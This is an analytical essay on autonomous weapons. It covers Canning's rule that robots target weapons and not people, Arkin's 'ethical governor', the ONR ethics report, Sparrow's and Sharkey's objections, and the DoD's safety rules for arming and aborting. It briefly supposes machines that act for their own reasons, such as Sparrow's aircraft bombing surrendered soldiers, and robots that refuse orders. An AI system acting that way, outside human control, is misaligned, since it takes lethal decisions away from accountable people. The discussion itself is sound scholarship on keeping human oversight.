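Canning expressed the concept as a pair of tables. Both sort a situation by whether the people in it are a military objective and whether the things are. He began with what the law allows:

| What the law allows | People are a military objective | People are not a military objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Things are a military objective** | Target all | Target things |
| **Things are not a military objective** | Target people | Can't target |

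An enemy tank with its crew inside falls under "target all". A rocket launcher that soldiers have left beside an occupied farmhouse falls under "target things", and an enemy general out for an unarmed walk falls under "target people". Nobody may attack a family in its own home. Canning then narrowed the table for machines that act on their own:

| What an autonomous machine may do | People are a military objective | People are not a military objective |
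|---|---|---|
| **Things are a military objective** | Target things, but not people | Target things |
| **Things are not a military objective** | Won't target | Can't target |

Only the column for people who are lawful targets has changed. The machine may attack the tank but may not aim at its crew, and it leaves the general alone. Canning wrote "can't" for the family because the law protects them, and "won't" for the general because only the designers' choice protects the general from the machine. A later commander or government could reverse that choice without breaking the law of armed conflict.

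If a robot may shoot at rifles that soldiers are holding, the concept would not require an operator's decision for most of the people the robot might kill. Almost every enemy soldier in a fight carries a weapon, which moves the situation from "won't target" to "target things, but not people". The machine could then shoot at the rifle without an operator's approval. Canning's own example of a case that needs a human decision is an attack to disable the enemy's command structure. Unarmed commanders are important targets, but there are few of them.

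Neither table accounts for bystanders. The rocket launcher by the farmhouse is a lawful target and the family is not, so the answer is "target things". But the rule against excessive harm to civilians still applies, so a machine that aims only at objects would still have to notice people, estimate how many its shot would hurt, and weigh that harm against the value of destroying the launcher. Canning's briefing covers this only in general terms, by citing the law and the discriminate use of force.

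Canning also cited landmines in support of the distinction. He noted that most countries had given up anti-personnel mines, while there was no comparable debate about anti-tank mines. He took this as a sign that the world objects more to attacking "the archer" than the bow. The example does suggest that a weapon aimed at equipment is easier to defend in public. But Canning himself wrote that the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they remain lethal for decades, which concerns how long they last rather than what they target. The two kinds of mine also differ in whom they endanger, because a person's weight can set off an anti-personnel mine within seconds of its being laid, while an anti-tank mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle. The comparison is therefore too loose to show that people would accept a robot that shoots at rifles.

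### From finding a weapon to recording the attack

The technologies Canning asked for in the 2006 briefing imply a sequence in which the robot finds a weapon, identifies it, warns the person holding it, drives that person away, destroys the weapon and keeps a record. This sequence is inferred, because no single slide shows the whole procedure.

Canning expected no single sensor to be a "Silver Bullet", so the robot would look for weapons with a combination of imaging radar, infrared and low-light cameras, and other sensors across the electromagnetic spectrum. Software would merge the readings, search the battlefield efficiently and recognise weapons automatically. Robots would also share data on weapons they had not encountered before. This would spread mistakes as quickly as useful discoveries. If one robot recorded a surveyor's tripod as a new type of mortar, every robot in the area might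 make the same error.

Canning wanted robots to attack "the weapons used by our enemies", but his list of technologies only covers recognising weapons. An insurgent, a policeman and a shopkeeper may all own the same model of rifle. The robot would have to work out whose side the owner was on. Better sensors cannot settle that, and it is close to the judgement about people that the concept was supposed to avoid.

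The robot would then tell the enemy that it was targeting his weapon and give him a chance to abandon it. Canning's example of a device for giving this warning was the Long-Range Acoustic Device, a loudspeaker that can carry a voice much further than an ordinary one. The warning works only if the person hears it, understands the language and has time to obey. The briefing does not specify how long the robot should wait.

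If the warning failed, the robot could use non-lethal means to separate the person from the weapon. Canning suggested Active Denial, a beam of millimetre waves that heats the skin until the person moves away. This is a reasonable way to clear the crew from a field gun, because the gun stays behind when they run. Separating a person from a rifle is harder, because someone who runs from the beam will probably take the rifle with them.

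Canning listed guns, missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers as ways to destroy the enemy's weapon. He expected a stabilised gun to shoot "faster and straighter than a human". He also wanted the robot to stay inside the enemy's "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts. An attacker inside that loop acts before the opponent has finished deciding. But a warning is useful only if the opponent has time to decide, so the robot cannot warn a person and stay inside his loop at the same moment. Canning did not say which should take priority. In practice the robot would probably skip the warning, since it may lose the fight if it pauses in front of an armed man.

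Another part of the briefing makes that more likely. Canning expected the robots to draw fire. Besides armour, he proposed that they "take out the source of incoming fire" ("Kill the source" on the slide), because the shooting would already have established hostile intent. If the source is a man with a rifle, the robot would skip the warning and the painful beam and shoot back at once. An uncrewed robot has less need than a soldier to do so, unless it is defending people nearby, but the briefing does not limit immediate return fire to that case.

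Finally, the robot would record its sensor data before and during each engagement, much as police cars carry video cameras. Canning worried that an enemy might trick a robot into killing the wrong people and that political support could then vanish almost instantly. He expected the recording to supply "direct evidence of enemy guilt". It could also show that nobody had tricked the robot and that the software had made a mistake. Guetlein wanted a fuller record, including the decision logic that led to the attack. Video of a woman with an umbrella, for example, would not tell an investigator why the software classified the umbrella as a rifle. Guetlein valued the accountability but complained that detailed records would invite second-guessing by critics.

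### Who turns the dial

When the target is a person, Canning's robot switches to remote control and an operator takes charge of the weapon. The briefing calls the control for switching modes a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy. Canning described only two settings, although the name suggests many. In one, the machine attacks weapons by itself, and in the other, a person is in the weapons-control loop. He did not say who chooses the setting or when, which heavily affects how much control people have.

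A commander could set it before the mission, as a ship's captain sets the conditions for Aegis. The robot would then need no operator during the patrol, which preserves the saving in manpower. But the commander would have to predict what the robot will meet. If the commander expects abandoned artillery and the robot instead finds a street full of men with rifles, it would keep shooting at weapons under a decision made for a different situation.

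Alternatively, an operator could watch the robot and turn the dial whenever people appear. This gives better control over each encounter but requires the operator's constant attention. Assigning one operator to each robot would lose the staffing savings that autonomy was meant to provide, but if one person watches ten robots, a dial may stay in the wrong position because that person is busy with another machine.

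An operator would have the least work if the robot called only when it needed one. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) describes Canning's proposal this way, as a rule that machines must get permission before targeting humans. But the software would determine when to call. If it mistook a man carrying a drill for an unattended machine gun on a tripod, it would register a weapon but no person and attack without calling, so the operator would have no chance to correct the mistake.

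The Register doubted that the rule could work in air defence. Doppler radar, which measures how fast an object is moving, has trouble distinguishing a crewed jet from a missile, and waiting for a person to decide might get the defenders killed. On Canning's terms, however, a fighter jet is itself a weapon, so the machine would not need permission to shoot it down. This resolves the practical difficulty, but it also means the rule does little to protect people who are inside a weapon.

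### A gun truck in a crowd and an attacking speedboat

Two hypothetical cases show where the concept helps. In the first, a patrolling robot detects a pickup truck 200 metres away in a crowded market, with a gunner behind a heavy machine gun bolted to the truck's bed.

The gun is fairly easy to find because it is large, metallic and has a familiar shape. It is a lawful target, and so is the gunner if he is an enemy fighter, so the answer in Canning's second table is "target things, but not people". The robot broadcasts a warning. If the gunner jumps down and runs, the concept has worked very well, because the robot can wreck the gun with a few accurate shots without killing anyone. A human soldier under the same rules of engagement might have shot the gunner without giving him the choice to leave.

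If the gunner stays, the crowd complicates the attack. Everyone in the market hears the warning, and some people may run into the line of fire. The painful beam would hit shoppers as well as the gunner. A missile would destroy the gun but also kill people around the truck, while bullets aimed at the gun might hit the gunner, pass through the truck or bounce off it. Somebody has to judge whether the expected harm to the shoppers is excessive, and the answer might change if the gunner started firing into the crowd. The concept allows the machine to make that judgement alone because its target is a gun.

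By contrast, the decision to attack an enemy officer sitting unarmed on an empty hillside is fairly simple once a person has established who he is, because there are no bystanders. Yet the concept requires an operator for this attack. Canning divided the work by what the weapon is aimed at, but the need for human judgement depends at least as much on who else is nearby. A better rule for the market would require an operator whenever civilians are close to the target, even if the target is a machine.

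In the second case, a speedboat with a crew of three heads for an anchored warship guarded by a robot boat. The speedboat is travelling at 20 metres a second, about 39 knots, and the robot identifies it as a threat at 1,000 metres, 50 seconds before it would reach the warship. If the robot spends 15 seconds on a warning and another 15 on non-lethal measures, the speedboat will be 400 metres away. The robot then has 10 seconds to shoot if it is to stop the speedboat before it comes within 200 metres.

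The weapon is hard to identify in this case. If the crew has packed the boat with explosives, the whole boat is the weapon, and destroying it will probably kill all three. If one of them has a rocket launcher, the robot should in principle aim at the launcher, but it would be unlikely to hit only that on a small boat bouncing over waves. The crew also cannot easily put down their weapon. They can turn away, stop the engine or jump overboard, and the robot must recognise each of these as giving up. Firing at the engine might be the best option, since it could stop the attack and leave the crew alive.

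The concept would let the machine do all this without approval, although three deaths are likely. The case for speed is stronger here than in the market, because the robot is protecting a crewed ship. But while the robot spends 30 seconds warning the crew and trying to turn them back, an operator could look at the pictures and decide whether it may shoot. Asking would cause no delay if the radio link worked and the operator was free. A robot that has time to warn its target usually has time to ask a person too, so the reason for leaving the operator out is usually the cost of having enough operators, and only rarely the speed of the attack.

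### Objections and replies

As soon as the briefing became public, journalists pointed out that attacking a weapon could kill the person holding it. Trimble and The Register both used the example of a robot that decides by itself to destroy an insurgent's AK-47. The insurgent dies, and his death counts as collateral damage. The Register compared this to taking guns from people's "cold dead hands".

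Canning had conceded that people might die as a "secondary consequence" of an attack on a weapon. The charge that the concept is a legal trick has a good answer. Killing an enemy fighter is lawful anyway, and a robot that first offers him a way out treats him better than the law requires. Calling a death "collateral damage" makes no legal difference here, because the attacker needs no excuse for killing a fighter, and if the man turns out to be a civilian, the phrase does not settle whether the attack was lawful. But this answer does not address the promise that men would target men. A bullet that hits a rifle held against a man's shoulder will very probably hit the man, and no person decided that he should die. This objection is convincing for small arms, but much less so for a radar station or a parked launcher, which the robot can destroy when nobody is near it.

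Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected in *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008) that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it, and could not even tell weapons from other things. He gave the example of a child who is shot after pointing her ice cream at a robot to share it. Canning's answer would be to combine several sensors and warn before shooting, but a small child is unlikely to understand the warning.

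Image recognition has improved greatly since 2008, and a modern system would seldom mistake an ice cream for a gun. But better cameras do not solve an example in Sharkey's 2009 article, in which a child is forced to carry an empty rifle. The robot would identify the rifle correctly and still be wrong to shoot at it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues similarly that detecting a firearm, even together with data on clothing, gestures and location, is not enough to make the adult handling it a valid target. Article 36, which campaigns on weapons law, was writing about attacks on people, and Canning could reply that his robot attacks only the rifle. But a rifle also has to be a military objective before anyone may attack it, and a shepherd's rifle usually isn't one.

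Existing weapons that aim at objects have the same limitation. Sharkey described the BLU-108, a bomb whose four small warheads detect and attack hot objects of a certain height. He wrote that they would destroy buses, cars and lorries if dropped over a civilian area. In his view, the weapon is lawful only because people judge accurately where to use it. He also pointed out that it covers only the area within 820 feet. A robot that patrols for hours has no such boundary unless somebody sets one. Canning's concept restricts the type of target but not the area or time of operation. Those limits would be simple to add and would probably prevent more mistakes than a better camera.

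The concept also faces a legal objection. In his own briefing, Canning quoted Major Craig Burton, who taught at the military's legal school, as saying that in many situations forces could target the person holding a gun, the gun or both, and "legally there's no difference". If so, aiming at the gun does not make a robot lawful. Legal reviewers would still ask whether its software can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

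Canning replied that he was deliberately restricting the targets more than the law requires. His proposal is better understood as a design rule, comparable to rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, although Trimble called it a new legal interpretation. Such a rule gives engineers a narrower recognition problem, since tanks and launchers have known shapes, while people are not marked as fighters or civilians. But it lasts only as long as somebody wants to keep it. A navy with robots that could find and hit rifles would need only a change of software or orders to let the robots shoot at the people holding the rifles.

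The warning works only if the armed person believes that the machine may kill him. In Canning's summary, the enemy has a choice of abandoning his weapon and living, or continuing to use it "and dying". A robot that could reliably break a rifle without hurting anyone would be much less frightening, and a fighter might keep shooting until he lost the rifle and then fetch another. The concept therefore relies on the danger to people, even though it treats their deaths as secondary.

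A defender can answer that police officers also threaten force to avoid using it, and that a threat saves lives if it persuades most people to surrender. This is fair, but it changes the moral argument. Sharkey traced the military's reasoning about unintended deaths to Thomas Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, under which it matters, among other things, whether a death was intended or was a means of winning. If the robot's designers want fighters to see that those who keep their weapons die, those deaths help make the next warning work, so it is difficult to call them a mere side effect, even if they are lawful on the whole.

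The fighter must also believe that he will be safe once he obeys. A soldier can see empty hands and understand that a man is surrendering. Canning's robot would have to detect that the man and his weapon are apart, stop aiming near him and let him walk away, even if he still has a pistol in his belt that the sensors classify as another weapon. If the robot shot a man who had dropped his rifle, others who saw this would have good reason to keep theirs.

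## Rival proposals: software that applies the laws of war, or no armed robots

Canning tried to make armed robots acceptable by limiting what they could target on their own. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would have let them attack people too, if software first checked each attack against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Critics doubted that either safeguard would be enough. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon did, and Noel Sharkey campaigned for an international ban.

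### Arkin's ethical governor

The Army Research Office funded Arkin's checking software, which he called an "ethical governor" after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. The software sits between the program that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands. When the control program outputs a command to attack, the governor allows it, changes the weapon or the aim, or blocks it.

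The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these with two kinds of stored rule. Prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement and forbid an attack. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the mission and require one. If D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, F₁ to Fₙ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, the robot may fire only if this is true:

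D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ)

A single prohibition blocks an attack, even if several obligations require it. The robot also holds fire unless an obligation requires the attack. This is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack a lawful target but doesn't oblige them to. But an officer who enters the rule "enemy convoys must be engaged" has in effect made a decision about every convoy the robot will meet, much as a captain does when setting the conditions for Aegis.

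Somebody has to choose the required certainty before the mission. If it is 95 per cent and the robot's estimates are accurate, one in twenty of the targets that only just qualify will be the wrong person or thing. A robot that is less certain than required could move to get a better look.

An attack that these rules permit must also pass a check on collateral damage. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every position from which the robot could release it and destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for the others, and keeps the least harmful one. It then compares that harm with the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target rated 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 justified a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. If the harm is too great, the governor tries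 a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

Each rule has a switch that turns it on or off, and the designers also meant the switch to record an operator's override. An override can therefore remove a protection as well as an unnecessary restriction. Changes to the stored law of armed conflict need "two-key permission", presumably the agreement of two people. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises operators of their responsibility before a mission. The governor permits no attack until somebody has accepted that responsibility. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would "discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements".

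### What the simulations tested

Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulator, on an uncrewed aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a zone where it may attack, and its control program proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applies.

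In another scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejects positions from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, and finds one that spares both. The people in the taxi may die, but the program treats their deaths as an acceptable level of harm, even though the convoy's importance is only 2 out of 5.

The taxi may have lost its chance of being spared because the governor stops searching at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, without checking whether a smaller one would hurt fewer people. In the team's hypothetical figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a civilian-casualty radius of 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. Four Hellfires would have had a 59 per cent chance between them (1 − 0.8⁴) if each shot were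 independent. Some commanders would surely accept those odds to spare the taxi, but the governor had already selected the bomb.

In both runs the software applied its rules as written, but the simulated aircraft had already identified the enemy with confidence, so the runs didn't test whether a robot could recognise the situation. The team called accurate target discrimination a "major assumption" of the research. In the cemetery, the hard problem would be telling soldiers from mourners, and the landmark rule would not help if the cemetery were missing from the map. Arkin had described his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in an earlier report, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

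The law is also hard to turn into numbers. Lin and colleagues asked whether forces may kill one high-ranking fighter if five civilians will die too, and pointed out that a robot might need an exact figure where the rules give none. The prototype's designers made up their own answer and built it into its five-point scale.

Arkin's best reply is that the robot has to be better than soldiers, not perfect. As Kiernan summarises the case in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems*, fatigue, fear, anger and the wish for revenge have all played a part in atrocities, and a machine has none of them. Arkin also wanted robots to hold their fire more readily than soldiers, since a robot needs no instinct for self-preservation. Canning's briefing instead had robots shoot back at once at whoever fired on them. Arkin's design is clearly safer for bystanders on this point.

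The governor cannot start an attack, so a navy could also add it to a weapon whose attacks a sailor has to approve. An attack would then go ahead only if the sailor approved it and the software did not block it. This is a more convincing use for the governor than replacing the sailor, although a crew might come to approve whatever the software let through, as the Patriot operators did. Arkin expected people to have less and less to do with each decision. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) begins from the observation that humans are "being progressively pushed further downstream".

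### The report for the Office of Naval Research

The Office of Naval Research paid Lin and colleagues for a preliminary study of the risks and ethics of military robots, meant to inform policymakers, the armed forces and the public. Their university's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group released it in February 2009. Its stated purpose was to guide research responsibly without seeking to "encumber" it, and to prevent a public backlash. Lin and colleagues noted that the defence department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

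They warned that a robot might misidentify people, malfunction, or fall into the hands of an enemy who reprograms it. They cited a semi-autonomous cannon that killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 in 2007. They also warned that governments might go to war more readily, soldiers might trust each other less with a robot recording them, and local people might resent being patrolled by machines. A robot might also refuse an order. If an officer orders it to attack a house full of insurgents and its sensors detect children behind the wall, someone must have decided beforehand whether the officer can override the robot.

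They gave most thought to what they called the first-generation problem, which is that nobody knows how dangerous a new robot is until it has been among people, and by then it may have killed some of them. They proposed testing the robot at length and in stages, starting in places without people and allowing possible contact with civilians only at the end. In their view, forces could deploy the robot once its mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

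This is sensible, but it would require extensive testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot wrongly attacks in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful attack. They would also need the soldier's error rate for comparison, and the result would hold only for encounters like those in the trial. Lin and colleagues conceded that a battlefield may differ greatly from a test range and that testing will not catch every flaw.

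For the early years they therefore suggested further limits, which forces could combine:

- keep lethal robots inside a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled
- let them attack only weapons or other machines, as Canning proposed
- give them no means of self-defence, so that they hold fire more readily
- arm them only with non-lethal or less lethal weapons until they prove reliable

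The last of these is the safest, because a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. The kill box is the weakest, because old, sick and frightened people often stay behind when a battle approaches. Having a robot treat everyone in the area as an enemy also reverses the presumption of civilian status that the defence department adopted in 2023.

Lin and colleagues also addressed Sharkey's worry that the military might use ethicists' work as an excuse for going ahead. They answered that this would be easy to spot, since anyone could see whether defence organisations ignored the experts' advice. Arkin's experience suggests it would not be so easy. When Hyman asked whether the defence department meant to use the governor, Arkin replied that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

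### Who can fairly answer for a robot's mistake

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It acts for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

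The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could not predict. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine out, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss. But artillery doesn't choose its targets, and the more a machine chooses its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow held that punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of soldiers would gain nothing.

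He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but cannot be held fully responsible for them. He thought a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, out of respect for the dead and because war crimes would otherwise go unpunished. He concluded that using these weapons would wrong either their victims or the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The aircraft in his example has something like beliefs and values of its own, while Arkin's governor applies rules that people wrote. A commander who sends out a robot known to mistake tripods for mortars can fairly be held responsible for the result. Responsibility is harder to assign, though less so than in Sparrow's example,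 if the robot's recognition software has learned from examples and makes a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

Lin and colleagues replied that a military robot is a tool with no goals of its own, so the officer who chose it is responsible unless a hidden fault makes the programmer or manufacturer responsible. Kiernan reports a similar reply from the philosopher George Lucas, who would apply product liability law, as with a faulty toaster that burns down a house. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would divide responsibility among the whole chain of command. A senior person could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do. The courts and the victims' families would then know whom to hold responsible, but Sparrow's objection was about fairness, and it is hard to see how agreeing in advance makes it fair to punish someone for an unforeseeable act.

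Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, gave the most thorough answer. They drew the opposite conclusion from the child-soldier comparison. Adults who arm children are plainly responsible for what the children do, because they gave weapons to people unfit to use them, and anyone who deploys an unfit robot is responsible in the same way. They compared a robot that is fit for use to a bridge. Public authorities decide how strong the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge falls because one of these parties failed, that party is to blame, but nobody is to blame if they all did their part and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. Simpson and Müller accepted that robots could likewise kill some civilians without anyone being at fault.

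They required that a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by a force that includes robots be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and also as low as technology allows. To show why this would be fair, they used a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are likely. A policy that cuts the total to 11 by raising the risk for one million people is objectionable, because it sacrifices those people for the rest. A policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half leaves 10 deaths and makes nobody worse off. Using robots that met both conditions would resemble the second policy, with the robots' own side in the half that faces no risk and the enemy's civilians in the other half.

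This answers Sparrow as far as accidents go, since we accept that bridges and medicines sometimes cause deaths for which no one is to blame. But the argument now depends on whether r₂ is lower than r₁. Simpson and Müller called that question deep and difficult, and cited Arkin for the view that r₂ probably will be lower and Sharkey for the opposite view. Their comparison also assumes that the war would happen with or without robots. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but made wars three times as frequent, the overall risk would rise by half.

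In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) changed his main objection to autonomous weapons, now arguing that using them fails to show respect for the enemy fighters they kill. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory. The reply has a point, because killing someone with a naval mine is no more respectful than killing them with a robot.

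### Safer designs and the case for a ban

In *Building a Better WarBot* (2008), Sparrow thought robotic weapons very likely had some ethical use. He advised the engineers who design them to make them at least as safe as the crewed systems they replace, with dependable radio links and reliable recognition of friendly forces. He also warned that robots can put people in danger, because soldiers will walk across a field that a robot has supposedly cleared of mines, and a commander may risk lives to recover an expensive machine.

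Sparrow warned that a remote operator may watch a massacre through the robot's camera, be unable to stop it, and then go home to dinner. He thought the worst systems would be those that leave operators believing they could have changed the outcome when they could not. An operator overseeing a robot with an abort button that works too slowly would be in this position, and might also take the blame.

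He doubted that Canning's rule would solve the problem of discrimination. It can be difficult to tell whose side an armed man is on, and an enemy may fire a mortar from a hospital car park, where destroying it could kill too many patients and visitors. A robot that avoided all such cases would be of limited use.

Sharkey's case against autonomous weapons begins with the same problem. As Kiernan summarises the critics' view, no definition of "civilian" or of disproportionate suffering is precise enough for a machine to apply in combat. The critics also fear that governments will fight more wars if their own soldiers are safe. Lin and colleagues objected that this reasoning would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine. Their objection is fair against the general argument, but autonomous weapons, unlike armour, let a government attack without sending anyone.

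In *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow (2009) proposed using arms control to limit robots' range, endurance and firepower, or to ban deploying them near other states in peacetime. Robots that can wait for long periods just outside a country's borders, he argued, would leave it little time to tell an attack from an accident. He also wanted states to resist autonomous weapons, though he expected this to be harder. He doubted that the military would keep its promise to leave people in control of killing, because radio links are an obvious target and a machine that doesn't need one has an advantage.

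Verification is the main weakness of any ban. Simpson and Müller point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as proof that many states can agree to give up a weapon. But an inspector can recognise a mine by looking at it. Sparrow noted that software may give two robots with identical engines, sensors and guns very different abilities, and that engineers could develop that software in simulation and install it later. A state could therefore show inspectors a boat that waits for approval, then change its software just before a war. A ban might still work through law and reputation, as many rules of war do, but it would depend on trust more than the mine treaty does.

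### Comparing the positions

| Position | Who picks the target | May a machine target people? | What it must perceive | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canning | The machine picks weapons; a person picks people | No, though people may die when it attacks a weapon | Weapons, their owners' side and bystanders | The robot's recordings supply evidence, but don't settle it |
| Arkin | The machine, subject to the governor | Yes, if the rules require it | Fighters, civilians, surrender, protected places and likely harm | The person who accepted responsibility before the mission |
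| Lin and colleagues | The machine, after staged testing | Eventually, with tighter limits at first | At least as much as a typical soldier | The commander, or the maker of a hidden fault |
| Sparrow | A person | No | Enough to inform the operator and recognise friendly forces | A person who really controlled the attack |
| Sharkey | A person | No | Enough for a person to judge the target | The people who chose the attack |

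In 2014 Dahlgren drew up its own chart ranking three positions by ethical gain and technical difficulty. The numbers must have been somebody's judgement, because no one had measured how often Arkin's governor or Canning's robot would kill the wrong person. The governor had run in a simulator with hypothetical weapon data, and the robot was a concept. Dahlgren was also poorly placed to judge the three positions impartially, because it had its own proposal to promote.

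Ethical gain also has to be measured against a baseline. A robot that warns a gun crew before it shoots is an improvement on a bomb dropped from the air, but perhaps not on a remotely controlled robot with an attentive operator. The two scales also have to be considered together, because a design brings its ethical gain only if engineers solve its technical problems. Suppose one design would score 10 for ethical gain but has a 20 per cent chance of working, and another would score 4 with an 80 per cent chance. Their expected gains are 2 and 3.2, so the less ambitious design is better, even without counting the people a failed design might kill.

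The ranking by difficulty is easier to defend, at least for targets such as parked missile launchers. But faced with a man holding a rifle, Canning's robot would need to make much the same judgement about him as Arkin's would.

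## Safety rules for the firing sequence and for lost communications

Canning, Arkin and their critics argued about which targets a robot may choose. An armed robot can also fire when nobody has chosen a target, because of a short circuit, a garbled radio message or a sailor pressing the wrong key. Safety engineers are responsible for preventing such shots. From 2005 the Navy led an effort to write safety rules for unmanned systems. These rules turned parts of the general idea of human oversight into features that builders can install and testers can check.

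### From the Navy's draft to the Pentagon's guide

In fiscal year 2005 the coordinator of the Pentagon's Joint Robotics Program asked the Navy to write safety guidance for all robotic projects. According to Kratovil (2006), in *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, the Office of the Secretary of Defense extended the task to every kind of unmanned system and stressed that it wanted guidance rather than orders. About 60 experts from government, industry and universities then worked in six groups. One group drafted the rules, called precepts, and the others dealt with weapons control, situational awareness, command and control, the system's states and modes, and definitions. Canning was in the command and control group.

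By October 2006 the drafters had written 24 rules for designers and a few for managers and operators. The final version, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), has 19 rules for designers. The drafters merged three rules about changing modes into one and moved three others into explanatory notes. Those three concerned reliable communications, gradual instead of sudden failure, and showing the operator the system's state. Moving them weakened them, because a programme has to account at its design reviews for any departure from a rule, but not from a note.

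Some of the rules that matter most for firing also changed:

| Subject | Draft of October 2006 | Guide of June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages | Launching or arming a weapon takes two messages, which "shall not originate within a launcher platform" | Firing takes two messages, and "both messages should not originate" within the launching vehicle |
| Weapon identity | The system identifies the weapon it is firing | The system identifies the weapon before it fires |
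| Abort | An authorized entity can stop a firing sequence and return the system to a safe state | An authorized entity can stop any operation and return the system to a safe state, "if possible" |
| Lost link | The system moves to a predetermined state if it loses the command link | The same applies if something corrupts the link |

Most of these changes made the rules clearer or broader, but the change to the two-message rule probably weakened it. Under the draft, neither message could come from the vehicle that carries the weapon. The final wording could mean the same, or only that the vehicle may not send both. The guide's examples seem to fit the looser reading better, since in one a satellite-navigation lock aboard an aircraft controls arming and the order to fire comes from elsewhere. The drafters also replaced "shall" with "should", a choice that, according to the guide, reflects how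 concerned safety engineers were.

Erwin reported in *No accidents* that these were the department's first comprehensive joint-service safety guidelines for unmanned vehicles. A review of more than 115 policy documents had found no department or service policy for 12 of the guide's 30 rules. Those 12 included the rules on valid commands, aborting and the two messages, although older design standards for fuzes and rocket motors covered parts of them. The guide's rules were not binding policy, because programme managers could adapt or replace them if they recorded why.

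### The rules in the order of a shot

If a robot boat with a machine gun and a smoke-grenade launcher leaves its pier to guard an anchored warship, the people on the pier must treat it as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state. The operator must check its state again before giving it a task. "Safe" means that the risk is acceptable for what the boat is doing at the time. Armed weapons are unsafe in storage, for example, but the guide counts them as safe "(except to the enemy)" when the system is engaging a target.

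The boat keeps electrical power away from the gun until as late as practical, so that a short circuit on the way out cannot fire it. This precaution can delay firing in an emergency. Some concepts of operations call for weapons to be ready as soon as possible, so the right moment to arm depends on the concept. A boat that has 50 seconds to stop a speedboat needs its gun powered up earlier than a robot watching a parked missile launcher does.

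Every command then has to pass a check on who sent it and whether the boat may carry it out in its current mode. In a test that the guide describes, the controller of one ground vehicle logged in to a second vehicle and took it over, although the second vehicle's controller had not released it. Checking the sender should prevent this, and checking the mode should stop the boat from arming its gun during maintenance, whoever gives the order.

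But a valid command can still be harmful. In another of the guide's examples, an operator orders a robot to drive off a cliff, and the robot obeys because the command is valid. An order to fire on a fishing boat could pass the check in the same way. Arkin's governor would have checked the order against the law of armed conflict, but none of the guide's rules requires a builder to install anything like it.

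The gun needs an arming message and then a firing message. The boat must also show the operator which weapon is about to fire. Otherwise, an operator who thinks he has selected a smoke grenade may fire the machine gun.

Finally, the operator must be able to abort "if possible", a fair qualification because nobody can recall a bullet after it is fired. According to the notes, designers should consider commands that arrive late or in the wrong order. This matters because an abort command is useless if the system processes a command to fire first. The abort command also has to be sent in time. Aboard the Gettysburg in 2024, the order to cease fire came after both missiles had finished their flights.

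### What a second message prevents

The two-message rule requires at least "two independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence", each resulting from a separate action. A robot that receives an arming message must not treat it as permission to fire, even if it has already selected a target. The rule is meant to prevent a single fault from both arming and firing a weapon.

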